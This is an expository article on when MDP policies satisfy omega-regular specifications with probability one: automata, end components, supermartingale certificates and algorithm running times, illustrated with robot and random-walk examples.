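# Almost-Sure Satisfaction of Omega-Regular Specifications in Markov Decision Processes, and Its Disagreement with Limit-Average Reward

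## Policies, temporal specifications and long-run average reward

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a model of a system in which an agent chooses actions and what happens next depends partly on chance. MDPs are the standard setting for reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act by trial and error, and for the formal verification of systems that behave randomly. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Much of the theory of MDPs concerns how to rank policies and find the best one.

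One way to rank policies is to specify which infinite behaviours of the system are acceptable, for example "visit the checkpoint again and again and never enter the flooded room", and compare the probability of acceptable behaviour under each policy. An omega-regular specification describes the acceptable behaviours in a form that a finite automaton can check. A policy satisfies the specification almost surely if it produces acceptable behaviour with probability one. Another way is to assign a number, the reward, to every step and compare the long-run average reward per step under each policy, called the limit-average reward.

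The two rankings can disagree, and this matters in practice. Most learning algorithms take rewards as input, but *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) points out that rewards written by hand often fail to capture the intended behaviour. A specification is easier to read and check. To use both, we need to know when a policy that maximises the reward also satisfies the specification.

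### Runs and policies

An MDP has a finite set of states, one of them initial, and a finite set of actions. A transition function T gives, for each state s and action a, the probability T(s, a)(s′) that the next state is s′. The MDP also has atomic propositions, such as "checkpoint" or "flooded", and a labelling function L that assigns to each state the propositions true there. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) labels states in this way. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* labels transitions instead, so that a specification can also refer to actions ("reach s without taking action a").

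A run is an infinite sequence s₀, a₁, s₁, a₂, s₂, … in which every transition has non-zero probability. Its labels L(s₀), L(s₁), L(s₂), … form an infinite word, and whether the run satisfies a specification depends only on this word.

A general policy σ maps each finite run, the history so far, to a probability distribution over the available actions. A positional policy depends only on the current state and always picks the same action there. A finite-memory policy also uses a finite number of memory states, which it updates during the run.

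An example from *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* shows why a policy can need memory. A car is either on the road or at a petrol station. On the road it can stay or drive to the station, and from the station it can only return. The task is to visit the station exactly once. A positional policy either never goes or goes every time the car is back on the road. A randomised policy with a fixed positive chance of going, however small, visits the station repeatedly with probability one. A policy with one bit of memory can solve the task by recording whether the car has already visited the station.

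Some policies need infinite memory. Suppose a robot is in one of two rooms and can stay or switch at each step. Its policy is to spend one step in the first room, two in the second, four in the first, eight in the second, and so on. The robot cannot count these ever longer stays with a finite set of memory states.

Once the policy σ is fixed, every finite beginning of a run has a probability. The probability of s₀, a₁, s₁, …, aₙ, sₙ is the product, over all steps i from 1 to n, of the probability that σ picks aᵢ after s₀, a₁, …, sᵢ₋₁ and the transition probability T(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ)(sᵢ). These probabilities determine the probability of every set of infinite runs that can be built from finite beginnings by complements and countable unions, including every set defined by an omega-regular specification. Under a finite-memory policy, the MDP becomes a finite Markov chain, which has no choices left and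 whose states record both the MDP's state and the policy's memory.

### Four patterns in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for verifying programs, is the most common specification language. Its formulas combine propositions with "not", "and", "or" and a few temporal operators. G φ ("always φ") means that φ holds from the current position onwards, and F φ ("eventually φ") means that φ holds now or later. Four patterns cover much of what people want to specify. In the table, b marks a forbidden place, c marks a checkpoint, and a marks anything else.

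| Pattern | Formula | A word that satisfies it | A word that violates it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| never b | G ¬b | a a a a a … | a a b a a a … |
| eventually c | F c | a a c a a a … | a a a a a … |
| infinitely often c | G F c | a c a c a c … | c c c a a a … |
| eventually always a | F G a | c c a a a a … | a c a c a c … |

The third formula nests one operator inside the other and requires that, at every position, some c is still to come, so c must occur infinitely often. The fourth reverses the order of the operators and requires a position after which only a occurs.

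The patterns differ in what we can learn from a finite observation. If a run violates "never b" or satisfies "eventually c", we can tell after finitely many steps. We can never tell this way whether a run satisfies "infinitely often c" or "eventually always a", because every finite prefix has one continuation that satisfies the formula and another that violates it.

The language has two more operators, X and U. X φ means that φ holds at the next position. The formula ψ U φ, "ψ until φ", means that φ holds at some position, now or later, and that ψ holds at every position before it. So (¬b) U c requires the agent to reach c without passing through b on the way. F is a special case of U, because F φ is the same as "true until φ", and G φ is the same as ¬F ¬φ. The petrol-station task becomes (¬p) U (p ∧ X G ¬p), where p marks the visit. This formula requires a visit at some position and none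 before or after it. Some older work defines "until" slightly differently. In *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive* (Wolper, 1983), ψ U φ also holds if φ never does, provided that ψ holds forever.

### What omega-regular specifications add

LTL cannot express every property that a finite automaton can check. The standard example, due to Wolper, is the property that p holds at every even position, with no constraint on the odd ones. A formula that starts with p and makes p and ¬p alternate is too strong, because it excludes the word in which p always holds.

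No other formula works either. For each i, there is a word in which p holds for the first i positions, fails once, and then holds forever. Wolper showed, by induction on the structure of formulas, that a formula with n next-operators has the same truth value on all such words with i greater than n. If positions are counted from zero, p fails at position i, so the property "p at every even position" is true when i is odd and false when i is even. Its truth value keeps alternating for i greater than n, so no formula with n next-operators can express it, whatever n is.

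An automaton needs only two alternating states to recognize this property. The property can be written as the regular expression (p; True)^ω, where ω stands for infinite repetition. Mukund's *Finite-state Automata on Infinite Inputs* similarly defines the omega-regular languages as finite unions of sets U V^ω, where U and V are regular languages and each infinite word consists of a finite beginning from U followed by infinitely many blocks from V. Every LTL formula describes an omega-regular language.

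Liu (2016) proved in *A Short Note on Infinite Union/Intersection of Omega Regular Languages* that the property "p recurs with some fixed period", where the period may be any number, is not omega-regular. If the gap between two occurrences of p is longer than an automaton's number of states, the automaton must repeat a state while reading it, so we can stretch the gap and the automaton will still accept. Stretching each gap more than the last produces an accepted word with no period.

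### How a Büchi automaton accepts an infinite word

An automaton for finite words accepts a word if it ends in an accepting state. An infinite word has no end, so acceptance has to depend on what keeps happening. A Büchi automaton has finitely many states, moves between them as it reads letters, and accepts an infinite word if it can read the word while taking some accepting transition infinitely often.

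Mukund's first example, with the letters changed to fit the patterns above, recognises "infinitely often c" with two states, q₀ and q₁. From either state, reading c leads to q₁ and reading any other letter leads to q₀. The accepting transitions are those that read c. On the word a a c a a c a a c … the automaton starts in q₀, stays there for two letters, moves to q₁ on the third, returns to q₀, and repeats this forever. Every third transition is accepting, so it accepts. On c c c a a a … it takes three accepting transitions and then no more, so it rejects. The length of the gaps between c's doesn't matter, so the automaton also accepts a word in which c occurs only at positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on.

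This automaton is deterministic because each state has exactly one move for each letter. A nondeterministic Büchi automaton can recognise "eventually always a" by jumping at some point to a second state where it can read only a. It accepts the word if every letter after some possible jump is a. No deterministic Büchi automaton can recognise this language. Suppose one did. It would accept a a a …, so it would take an accepting transition after finitely many letters. If we insert a c at that point and continue with a's, the new word is still "eventually always a", so another accepting transition must follow, and we can insert another c after it. Repeating this gives a word that the automaton accepts even though it contains infinitely many c's and so is not "eventually always a".

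The nondeterministic version is a problem in an MDP because the right moment to jump can depend on the future, and a policy has access only to the past. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez et al., 2018) avoids this by using Büchi automata with suitably restricted nondeterminism. The other common remedy is to keep the automaton deterministic and use a richer acceptance condition. A Rabin condition consists of several pairs, each with a good set and a bad set. The automaton accepts if, for at least one pair, it visits the good set infinitely often and the bad set only finitely often. For "eventually always a", one pair is enough, in which transitions that read a are good and all others are bad. Deterministic Rabin automata recognise exactly the omega-regular languages.

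### Satisfaction with probability one

Let Φ be the set of words that a specification allows. The satisfaction probability of a policy σ is

P(sat) = Pr[ L(r) ∈ Φ | σ ],

the probability that a run r produced under σ has its label word in Φ. The policy satisfies the specification almost surely if P(sat) = 1.

Almost-sure satisfaction is weaker than satisfaction on every run. Suppose a fair coin is tossed forever and heads is labelled c. The only run that violates "eventually c" is the one that shows tails forever. This run is possible, since each of its steps has probability 1/2, but its first n tosses have probability 1/2ⁿ. The whole run therefore has probability at most 1/2ⁿ for every n, so its probability is zero and P(sat) = 1. "Infinitely often c" also has P(sat) = 1, although infinitely many runs violate it. Each violating run has only finitely many heads, so it consists of a finite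 string followed by tails forever. There are only countably many such runs, and each has probability zero, so their total probability is zero.

A coin that lands heads with probability one in a million gives the same result. The result would change if the chance of heads shrank fast enough from toss to toss. If the chances on successive tosses are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, the probability of never seeing heads is about 0.58. A policy with infinite memory can randomise between its actions in this way, but a finite-memory policy cannot, because it uses only finitely many different probabilities.

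For "never b" the two readings are equivalent. A run that violates it enters b after finitely many steps, and those steps have positive probability. So if any run possible under the policy enters b, P(sat) is below one.

### Limit-average reward

A reward function assigns a number to each transition. Write rᵢ for the reward of the i-th step. The limit-average reward of a policy σ is

J(σ) = lim inf (n → ∞) of (1/n) · E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ | σ ],

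the expected average over the first n steps as n grows. The lower limit, lim inf, is the value that the averages keep returning close to from above or below and eventually never fall short of by more than an arbitrarily small amount. The definition needs it because the averages may never settle. Take the robot that stays in its two rooms for one, two, four, eight steps and so on, and pay it 1 for each step in the first room and 0 in the second. Its running average swings between values near 2/3 and values near 1/3 forever, so J = 1/3.

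Hahn and colleagues instead use the upper limit, which would give 2/3 in the same example. The choice does not affect the best achievable value in a finite MDP because, as Kazemi and colleagues note, some optimal policy depends only on the current state, and its averages converge. One can also define the average separately for each run. According to *Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models* (2025), the upper and lower limits then agree on almost all runs of a finite Markov chain, so the choice does not matter for any finite-memory policy.

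### The checkpoint robot

Hahn and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two criteria by comparing a policy that is certain to make progress every ten steps with one that has a one-half chance of never making progress and otherwise makes progress at every step. Their comparison can be modeled as an MDP in which a robot makes a single decision.

The robot begins in an unlabelled start state with two actions, slow and fast. Slow leads into a loop of ten states, which the robot goes round forever. One state is labelled c for "checkpoint" and the other nine are unlabelled, so the robot visits c once every ten steps. Fast leads with probability 1/2 to an absorbing state (one the robot can never leave) labelled c, and otherwise to an absorbing state labelled b for "flooded room". The specification is "visit c infinitely often and never enter b", in symbols G F c ∧ G ¬b. An automaton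 for it can be built by adding a third state to the two-state automaton for "infinitely often c". Reading b leads to this third state, which has no way out and no accepting transition.

The robot never returns to the start state, so its only choice comes at the first step. There are two positional policies, "choose slow" and "choose fast", and any other policy is equivalent to choosing between them at random. The robot receives a reward of 1 for every step that ends in a state labelled c, and 0 for every other step. We can now compare the two policies by satisfaction probability and by limit-average reward.

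## Checking whether a given policy satisfies a specification with probability one

We can see by inspection that the robot's slow policy satisfies the specification with probability one and its fast policy does so with probability 1/2. For a larger MDP, we need a procedure. It takes a finite-memory policy and a deterministic automaton for the specification, and has four steps.

1. Fix the policy, so that the MDP becomes a finite Markov chain.
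2. Run the chain in step with the automaton. The combined system, called the product, is again a finite Markov chain.
3. Find the recurrent classes that the product can reach from its initial state. A recurrent class is a set of states that the chain never leaves once it has entered, and within which it can get from every state to every other.
4. Check, for each of these classes, whether a run that keeps using all of its transitions forever meets the acceptance condition. If so, the class is accepting.

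P(sat) is the probability that the run enters an accepting class, so it equals one exactly when every reachable class is accepting.

### The product construction

Hahn and colleagues define a product state as a pair (s, q), where s is a state of the system and q is the automaton's state just before it reads the label of s. If the policy has memory, s includes the memory state. The product moves from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with the probability that the chain moves from s to s′ if the automaton goes from q to q′ on reading L(s), and with probability zero otherwise. A product transition is accepting if the automaton's transition is accepting.

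Because the automaton is deterministic, each run of the chain corresponds to exactly one run of the product, and probabilities carry over unchanged.

The car that must visit the petrol station exactly once shows why the chain alone is not enough. Suppose that whenever the car is on the road, it drives to the station with probability 0.1. Road and station then form a single recurrent class, which contains no information about how many visits are allowed. An automaton for the task counts visits as "none", "one" or "more", and its accepting transitions are those that stay in "one". In the product, a car on the road with count "one" can still go back to the station, so the only recurrent class has count "more". That class is rejecting, so P(sat) = 0. Under the policy with one bit of memory, the product ends on the road with count "one" and stays there, so P(sat) = 1.

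### Why only the recurrent classes matter

A finite chain can reach a recurrent class from any state s. Among the states reachable from s, let t be one that can reach the fewest states. Any state u reachable from t can reach only states that t can reach, and it cannot reach fewer, since u is also reachable from s. So u can reach t, and the states reachable from t form a recurrent class.

Let n be the number of product states and δ the smallest non-zero transition probability. A shortest path into a recurrent class has fewer than n steps, so from any state the chain enters one within n steps with probability at least δⁿ. The probability that it has not done so after kn steps is at most (1 − δⁿ)ᵏ. This bound goes to zero as k grows, so the chain enters a recurrent class almost surely.

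The same bound applies inside a class. From any state in the class, the chain takes any given transition of the class within the next n steps with probability at least δⁿ. So after every point in time it almost surely takes that transition again, and therefore takes it infinitely often. Almost all runs that enter a class thus take exactly the transitions of that class infinitely often. Büchi and Rabin conditions depend only on which transitions a run takes infinitely often, so they can be checked on each class. A class is accepting under a Büchi condition if it contains an accepting transition, and under a Rabin condition if, for at least one pair, it contains a good transition and no bad one.

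To compute P(sat), let the unknown x(u) be the probability of acceptance from product state u. Then x(u) is 1 in accepting classes and 0 in rejecting ones. Everywhere else, x(u) is the probability-weighted average of x over the successors of u. These linear equations have exactly one solution. Established tools for finite chains combine graph algorithms and linear algebra in this way, as Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2024) note in *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales*.

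### The checkpoint robot

The two states of the robot's automaton that came from "infinitely often c" have the same moves and the same accepting transitions, so we can merge them into one state, "safe", where reading c is still accepting. We call the third state, which the automaton enters on reading b, "trap".

| Policy | Reachable recurrent class | Accepting? | Probability of entering it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
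| slow | the ten loop states, each with "safe" | yes, one transition reads c | 1 |
| fast | the absorbing checkpoint with "safe" | yes | 1/2 |
| fast | the flooded room with "trap" | no | 1/2 |

So P(sat) = 1 for slow and 1/2 for fast. The product also pairs the flooded room with "safe" for the single step before the automaton reads b, but that state belongs to no recurrent class.

### Dependence on the support

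Finding the classes and testing them requires only the support, the set of transitions with non-zero probability. The exact probabilities are needed only for the linear equations. If fast succeeded with probability 0.999 instead of 1/2, its P(sat) would be 0.999, but it would still fail the almost-sure test. If the robot stayed where it was with probability 0.3 at every step of the slow loop, each loop would take longer on average, but P(sat) would still be 1. The same applies to the policy's own probabilities. A policy that picks fast one time in a hundred has P(sat) = 0.995 and fails the test because the flooded room is reachable.

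A change in the support can change the answer, however small the probability involved. Suppose that one state of the slow loop leads to the flooded room with probability one in a million. The robot can then leave the loop, so the loop is no longer a recurrent class, and the flooded room is the only one left. P(sat) drops from 1 to 0. It stays at 0 if we reduce the probability to one in a billion, and returns to 1 only if we remove the transition.

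### A random walk with infinitely many states

The product is also well defined for systems with infinitely many states, and *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) uses it for countable and continuous state spaces. The test by recurrent classes does not extend to these systems.

Suppose a random walk on 0, 1, 2, … moves up with probability p and down with probability 1 − p, where 0 < p < 1, except at 0, where it always moves to 1. The specification is "visit 0 infinitely often". For every such p, the walk can get from every state to every other and the support is the same, so a test based on the support must give the same answer for every p.

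Let h be the probability that a walk at 1 ever reaches 0. It either steps down at once, or steps up to 2 and then has to come down twice, each time with probability h. Hence

h = (1 − p) + p h².

The solutions are h = 1 and h = (1 − p)/p. The smaller one is correct, because the probability of reaching 0 within k steps starts at zero, grows with k and never exceeds either solution. If p ≤ 1/2, then h = 1 and the walk almost surely returns to 0 infinitely often. If p > 1/2, then h < 1. The probability of at least k returns is hᵏ, which goes to zero as k grows, so P(sat) = 0.

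The finite-state argument fails because the walk needs at least n steps to reach 0 from state n, so no fixed number of steps gives it a fixed minimum chance of reaching 0 from every state.

The case p = 1/2 is the most interesting for comparing specifications with average reward. Let m be the expected time to get from 1 to 0. For p < 1/2, m = 1 + 2pm, since an upward step leaves two levels to descend, so m = 1/(1 − 2p). A trip from 0 back to 0 takes 1 + m steps on average, so the walk spends a share 1/(1 + m) of its time at 0. At p = 1/2 the equation becomes m = 1 + m, which has no finite solution. The walk still returns to 0 with probability one, but the expected return time is infinite and the long-run share of time at 0 is zero.

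| p | Probability of ever returning to 0 | P(sat) | Expected return time | Long-run share of time at 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1/6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | infinite | 0 |
| 0.6 | 2/3 | 0 | infinite | 0 |

At p = 1/2 the expected number of returns grows like the square root of the time, from about 80 in the first 10,000 steps to about 800 in the first million. If each visit to 0 gives a reward of 1, the limit-average reward is the same for p = 0.5 and p = 0.6, although P(sat) drops from 1 to 0. This cannot happen in a finite chain, which spends a positive fraction of its time in every state of a recurrent class once it enters that class.

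### Supermartingale certificates

With infinitely many states we cannot list the classes, but we can sometimes prove almost-sure satisfaction by finding a certain kind of function on the states. A supermartingale is a random process whose expected next value is never above its current value. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy developed a certificate based on supermartingales that works for all omega-regular specifications.

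They use deterministic automata with a Streett condition, which is the negation of a Rabin condition. It consists of pairs (A, B) of sets of states, and a run must satisfy every pair by visiting A only finitely often or B infinitely often. For "infinitely often c", A contains all states and B those labelled c. A Streett supermartingale for (A, B) is a function V from the product states to the non-negative numbers, with constants ε, M > 0, such that after one step the expected value of V

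- has fallen by at least ε if the current state is in A but not in B,
- has risen by at most M if the current state is in B,
- has not risen if the current state is in neither.

If such a function exists for each pair, the specification holds almost surely. Abate and colleagues derive this from a convergence theorem of Robbins and Siegmund. The main reason is that, until the run reaches B, each visit to A lowers V by at least ε in expectation, and V cannot fall below zero. So from a state with V = v, the expected number of visits to A before the next visit to B is at most v/ε. If a run had a positive chance of visiting A infinitely often and B only finitely often, then from some point on this expected number would be infinite, contradicting the bound.

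For the random walk with p < 1/2, V(n) = n works. Its expected value falls by 1 − 2p in one step from every n ≥ 1 and rises by 1 from 0. With p = 0.4, the bound on the expected time to reach 0 from n is n/0.2 = 5n, which equals the true expected time.

At p = 1/2 the specification holds almost surely, but this certificate cannot prove it because no such V exists. If one did, V(n) − ε would be at least the average of V(n − 1) and V(n + 1) for every n ≥ 1. Each increment V(n + 1) − V(n) would then be smaller than the one before by at least 2ε, so the increments would become negative and V would eventually fall below zero.

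### How much the certificates can prove

Abate and colleagues left open which problems have a certificate of this kind, a question Kura and Unno (2025) address in *A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification*. They first drop the requirement that V rise by at most M in B, a requirement the argument above never used. Without it, a certificate exists exactly when the expected number of visits to A before reaching B is finite from every state.

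Some programs have a suitable V only if the requirement is dropped. Consider a program without randomness in which an inner loop counts down from n to zero, after which the outer loop increases n by one and starts again. The specification that the program enters the inner loop finitely often or the outer loop infinitely often clearly holds. But V must decrease on each of the n inner steps in a round, so its rise at the outer loop has to grow with n, and no constant M is large enough. Without the bound, V can be the number of remaining inner steps plus one.

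To handle cases where the expected time is infinite, Kura and Unno replace the single number with a list of numbers, in which an expected drop in an earlier entry allows any rise in later ones. In one of their examples, a chain jumps from 0 to 2, 4, 8, … with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … and then counts down to 0. It visits 1 infinitely often, but the expected time to reach 1 from 0 is infinite because the countdown after each possible jump adds at least 1/2 to the expectation. The pair (1, 0) at 0 and (0, x − 1) at x > 0 certifies that the chain visits 1 infinitely often, because the first entry drops on the jump and the second drops during the countdown.

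Even these lists fail for the fair random walk. The proof is essentially the argument about increments, applied to one entry of the list. A certificate that works for the walk assigns each state a probability distribution over the number of remaining visits to A. Kura and Unno prove that such certificates exist whenever a Markov chain satisfies the condition almost surely from every state, but they know of no algorithm for finding them. For this walk, solving for h directly is much easier.

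### Finding certificates automatically

The weaker certificates are useful because a solver can search for them. The user fixes the form of V, for example linear in the state variables, and leaves the coefficients unknown. The conditions on V then become inequalities that must hold in all relevant states. Abate and colleagues also search for an invariant, a set that contains the initial state and the system cannot leave. V then need not satisfy the conditions in states that never occur. They can also leave parameters of the policy unknown.

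In one example, x starts at 100, and each step multiplies it by a control parameter κ and adds noise between −0.1 and 0.1. The specification requires x to settle between −1 and 1 without ever dropping below −1. With κ = 1/2, V can be x + 1 while the automaton is waiting for x to settle and 0 afterwards. While x is at least 1, each step reduces V in expectation by at least 1/2, from x + 1 to x/2 + 1. An invariant shows that x never goes below −0.2 and never leaves the interval again once it has settled.

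Their prototype solved each of its eleven benchmarks in under 30 seconds. Kura and Unno compared several kinds of certificate on nine benchmarks, some of which they had designed to show the differences between the kinds. Using linear functions, their program found Streett supermartingales for five benchmarks, the version without the bound M for eight, and lists for all nine. If a search fails, the specification may still hold and have a certificate of a different form, or only one that no known method can find.

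If P(sat) is below one, none of these certificates can exist, but a related method can still give a lower bound on P(sat). *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a walk starts between 2 and 3, adds a number drawn uniformly from −2 to 1 at each step, and stops forever if it passes 100. The specification requires the walk to be at or below 0 infinitely often. The walk drifts downwards but has a small chance of passing 100, so P(sat) is below one.

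Henzinger and colleagues use automata with restricted nondeterminism and combine two functions. The first bounds the probability of ever leaving a safe region, and the second is a certificate of the kind above that has to work only inside that region. Here x − 100 can serve as the safety function. It starts at −97 or lower and falls by 1/2 per step in expectation, and its changes lie in an interval of length 3. Their bound on the probability of leaving the region is then exp(8 · (1/2) · (−97) / 3²), or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹, so P(sat) is at least one minus this number.

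### Specifications about the distribution over states

The specifications so far concern individual runs. Distributional specifications instead concern how the probabilities of being in each state change over time. *Omega-Regular Verification and Control for Distributional Specifications in MDPs* (Akshay, Neysari and Žikelić, 2025) develops certificates for them. Once the policy and the initial distribution are fixed, the sequence of distributions μ₀, μ₁, μ₂, … is deterministic, so it either satisfies the specification or does not, and there is no P(sat) to compute.

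Their running example has states A, B and C. Under the policy considered, A leads to B, B leads to C, and C leads to A or back to C with probability 1/2 each. If each state starts with probability 1/3, the probability of being in B converges to 1/4. The specification "infinitely often, the probability of B is at least 0.249" therefore holds. With a threshold of 0.3, the specification fails, even though almost every run visits B infinitely often.

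Questions about the distribution over states can be much harder than questions about runs, even in a finite chain. Akshay and colleagues note that deciding whether the probability of being in some state ever equals exactly 1/4 is at least as hard as the Skolem problem, which asks whether a sequence defined by a linear recurrence ever reaches zero. Nobody knows whether an algorithm can decide the Skolem problem for every such sequence. Supermartingale certificates track the expected change of a function along random runs, so they do not directly apply to questions about distributions. Akshay and colleagues instead use certificates that assign a value to each pair of a distribution and an automaton state, and their algorithm searches for linear ones.

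## Finding a policy that satisfies a specification with probability one

The four-step check takes a policy as input, and trying every policy is infeasible. An MDP with 100 states and two actions in each has 2¹⁰⁰ positional policies and infinitely many policies with memory. We can avoid this search by finding where in the MDP a run can stay forever.

We again run the system in step with a deterministic automaton. Because we haven't fixed a policy yet, the product is now an MDP instead of a Markov chain. The table shows a small product in which a robot moves between five places. The only accepting transition leads from the dock back to the hall, so the robot has to take it infinitely often to satisfy the specification.

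| State | Action | Next state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| hall | wait | hall |
| hall | door | dock (1/2) or hall (1/2) |
| hall | shortcut | dock (0.9) or yard (0.1) |
| dock | return | hall, accepting |
| yard | wait | yard |
| yard | go | ramp |
| ramp | climb | dock (0.9) or pit (0.1) |
| pit | wait | pit |

### End components

An end component consists of some states and, for each of them, at least one of its actions. None of these actions can lead out of the set, and the robot can use them to get from any state in the set to any other. The hall with "door" and the dock with "return" form an end component. The hall with only "wait" is another, and the hall and the dock with all three actions are a third. "Shortcut" belongs to no end component because it can lead to the yard, the only way back from the yard is the ramp, and climbing the ramp can end in the pit, which has no exit.

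A recurrent class of a Markov chain is an end component in which each state has a single action. If two end components share a state, their union is also an end component (*An O(n²) Time Algorithm for Alternating Büchi Games*, 2011). Each state therefore lies in at most one maximal end component, meaning one that is not part of a larger end component. The example has three maximal end components: the hall and dock with "wait", "door" and "return"; the yard with "wait"; and the pit.

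End components matter because of two facts due to Luca de Alfaro. The first is that under any policy, the states and actions that a run uses infinitely often almost surely form an end component. Suppose a run uses action a in state s infinitely often, and a can lead to s′. Each use has the same positive chance of leading to s′, whatever happened before, so the run almost surely visits s′ infinitely often. No action in the set therefore leads out of it. Every state in the set also has an action in the set, because the run uses at least one of the finitely many actions there infinitely often. The states are connected because the run eventually uses only these states and actions and keeps returning to all of them. This argument also covers policies with infinite memory, which do not produce a finite Markov chain.

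Once inside an end component, a policy can stay there forever and almost surely visit all of the component's states and use all of its actions infinitely often. One such policy chooses uniformly at random among the component's actions at each state. This works because it makes the component a recurrent class of a finite Markov chain.

### The best satisfaction probability

An end component is accepting if a run that stays in it and takes all of its transitions infinitely often meets the acceptance condition. By the first fact, almost every run that satisfies the specification ends up in an end component and takes all of its transitions infinitely often. Acceptance depends only on the transitions a run takes infinitely often, so this component must be accepting. P(sat) under any policy is therefore at most the maximum probability of reaching an accepting end component.

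By the second fact, a policy can achieve this probability. It first maximises its chance of reaching an accepting end component. Once inside one, it stays there and, with probability one, visits all its states and takes all its actions infinitely often. The maximum P(sat) therefore equals the maximum probability of reaching an accepting end component. Hahn and colleagues use this equality as the starting point for learning.

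In the example, the hall and dock form an accepting end component, so the best P(sat) is 1 from either of them. It is 0.9 from the ramp or the yard, and 0 from the pit. Starting from the hall, P(sat) = 1 if the robot always uses the door. If it takes the shortcut once and uses the door afterwards, it ends up in the pit with probability 0.1 · 0.1, so P(sat) = 0.99. If it always takes the shortcut, it risks the pit with probability 0.01 on every trip and eventually falls in, so P(sat) = 0.

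To compute the maximum probabilities of satisfying the specification, let x(u) be 1 for every state u in an accepting end component. For every other state, x(u) is the maximum, over the actions in u, of the average of x over the next states, weighted by their probabilities. Unlike the equations for a fixed policy, these can have more than one solution. In the yard the equation is x(yard) = max(x(yard), x(ramp)), which holds for every value of x(yard) from 0.9 upwards because waiting leads back to the yard. The correct probabilities are the smallest solution, which linear programming finds in polynomial time.

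How we find the accepting end components depends on the acceptance condition:

- For a Büchi condition, we look for maximal end components that contain an accepting transition.
- For a Rabin condition, we take each pair in turn, delete every action that can produce a bad transition, and look for maximal end components of the rest that contain a good one.
- For a Streett condition with pairs (A, B), we look for maximal end components that contain states of some A but none of the matching B. We delete those states of A, decompose what is left, and repeat. Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues (2019), in *Near-Linear Time Algorithms for Streett Objectives in Graphs and MDPs*, describe this as the basic algorithm.

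### The classical algorithm for almost-sure Büchi objectives

We can find the states where P(sat) = 1 is possible without solving the equations. For a Büchi condition, a simple algorithm finds them all by deleting the other states.

1. Find the states from which some path leads to an accepting transition.
2. If all remaining states have such a path, stop. These states are the answer.
3. Otherwise, delete the states without one. Then delete every action that can lead to a deleted state and every state that has no actions left, until there is nothing more to delete.
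4. Return to step 1.

In the first round of the example, only the pit has no path to the accepting transition. We delete the pit and the action "climb", which can lead to it. The ramp has no other action, so we delete the ramp and then the action "go". The yard stays for now, because the robot can still wait there.

In the second round, the yard no longer has a path to the dock, so we delete the yard and the shortcut. In the third round, the hall and the dock still have a path to the accepting transition, so the algorithm stops and returns these two states.

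To prove the algorithm correct, we first show by induction that no policy has P(sat) = 1 from any deleted state. If a state was deleted because it had no path to an accepting transition, a run from it can reach such a transition only by entering a state deleted earlier. If a state was deleted because it had lost all its actions, each of those actions has a positive probability of leading to a state deleted earlier.

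A single positional policy has P(sat) = 1 from every remaining state. In each state, it picks an action that can take an accepting transition immediately or bring the run one step closer to one. All remaining actions lead only to remaining states, so every recurrent class under this policy contains an accepting transition. In the hall, the policy picks "door" because waiting, though safe, would never get the robot to the dock.

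The algorithm uses only the support of each transition distribution, that is, which successor states have positive probability. Chatterjee, Joglekar and Shah (2015), in *Average case analysis of the classical algorithm for Markov decision processes*, say that probabilistic verification tools usually run this kind of analysis before computing probabilities. They add that P(sat) = 1 is often the natural requirement for randomised distributed algorithms, and that a sensible threshold below one is hard to choose when the model itself is a simplification.

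### Running time

With n states and m transitions, each round takes time proportional to m, and each round except the last deletes at least one state, so the total time is at most of order n·m. The bound is tight, as we can see by extending the example to a chain of yards and ramps. Climbing ramp 1 leads to the dock or the pit, and climbing any later ramp i leads to the dock or yard i − 1. The robot can wait in every yard, so each round deletes only one yard and the next ramp, and the number of rounds grows in proportion to n.

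Later algorithms improved this bound to n², which is better for graphs with many transitions, and to m√m, which is better for graphs with few. The smaller of the two is at most m·n^(2/3). *Algorithms and Conditional Lower Bounds for Planning Problems* (2018) gives this as the best bound at the time for finding maximal end components, and notes that once these are known, finding the states that can almost surely reach a given target takes linear time. A year later, Chatterjee and colleagues found a randomised algorithm whose expected running time is linear up to logarithmic factors, for both maximal end components and almost-sure Streett objectives. They left open whether a deterministic algorithm can match it.

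Large models often have too many states to list. Symbolic algorithms store whole sets of states as decision diagrams, and their running time is measured by the number of operations on these sets. For a model with n states and m transitions, the classical algorithm needs up to about n² operations. *Symbolic algorithms for qualitative analysis of Markov decision processes with Büchi objectives* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2012) reduced this to n√m. It also gave an algorithm that finds both winning and losing states as it runs, so it can stop early if we only need the answer for one state. *Symbolic Time and Space Tradeoffs for Probabilistic Verification* (2021) finds maximal end components in about n^1.5 operations, but stores about √n sets at once.

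Algorithms with better worst-case bounds have not always been faster in practice. *INTERLEAVE* (2025) cites an evaluation in which the simplest symbolic method was the fastest. This method splits the graph into strongly connected components, deletes the actions that can leave their component, and repeats. The algorithm proposed in *INTERLEAVE* deletes such actions while still splitting the graph, and it was faster than the earlier methods in the paper's experiments.

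The classical algorithm also runs much faster on average than in the worst case. For random graphs in which each state has a bounded number of successors, Chatterjee, Joglekar and Shah proved that the expected number of rounds grows at most logarithmically with the number of states n, and that the average running time is linear. If all graphs on n states are equally likely, the probability of needing more than a constant number of rounds is below (3/4)ⁿ.

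The second result has little bearing on the models people build. When all graphs are equally likely, each possible edge is present with probability 1/2. In a large graph of this kind, almost any state can reach any other in two steps, so there is usually nothing to delete. The result for bounded numbers of successors is closer to practice, but it still assumes random successors, and the chain of yards and ramps shows how much structure can matter.

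### Automata that cannot wait for the future

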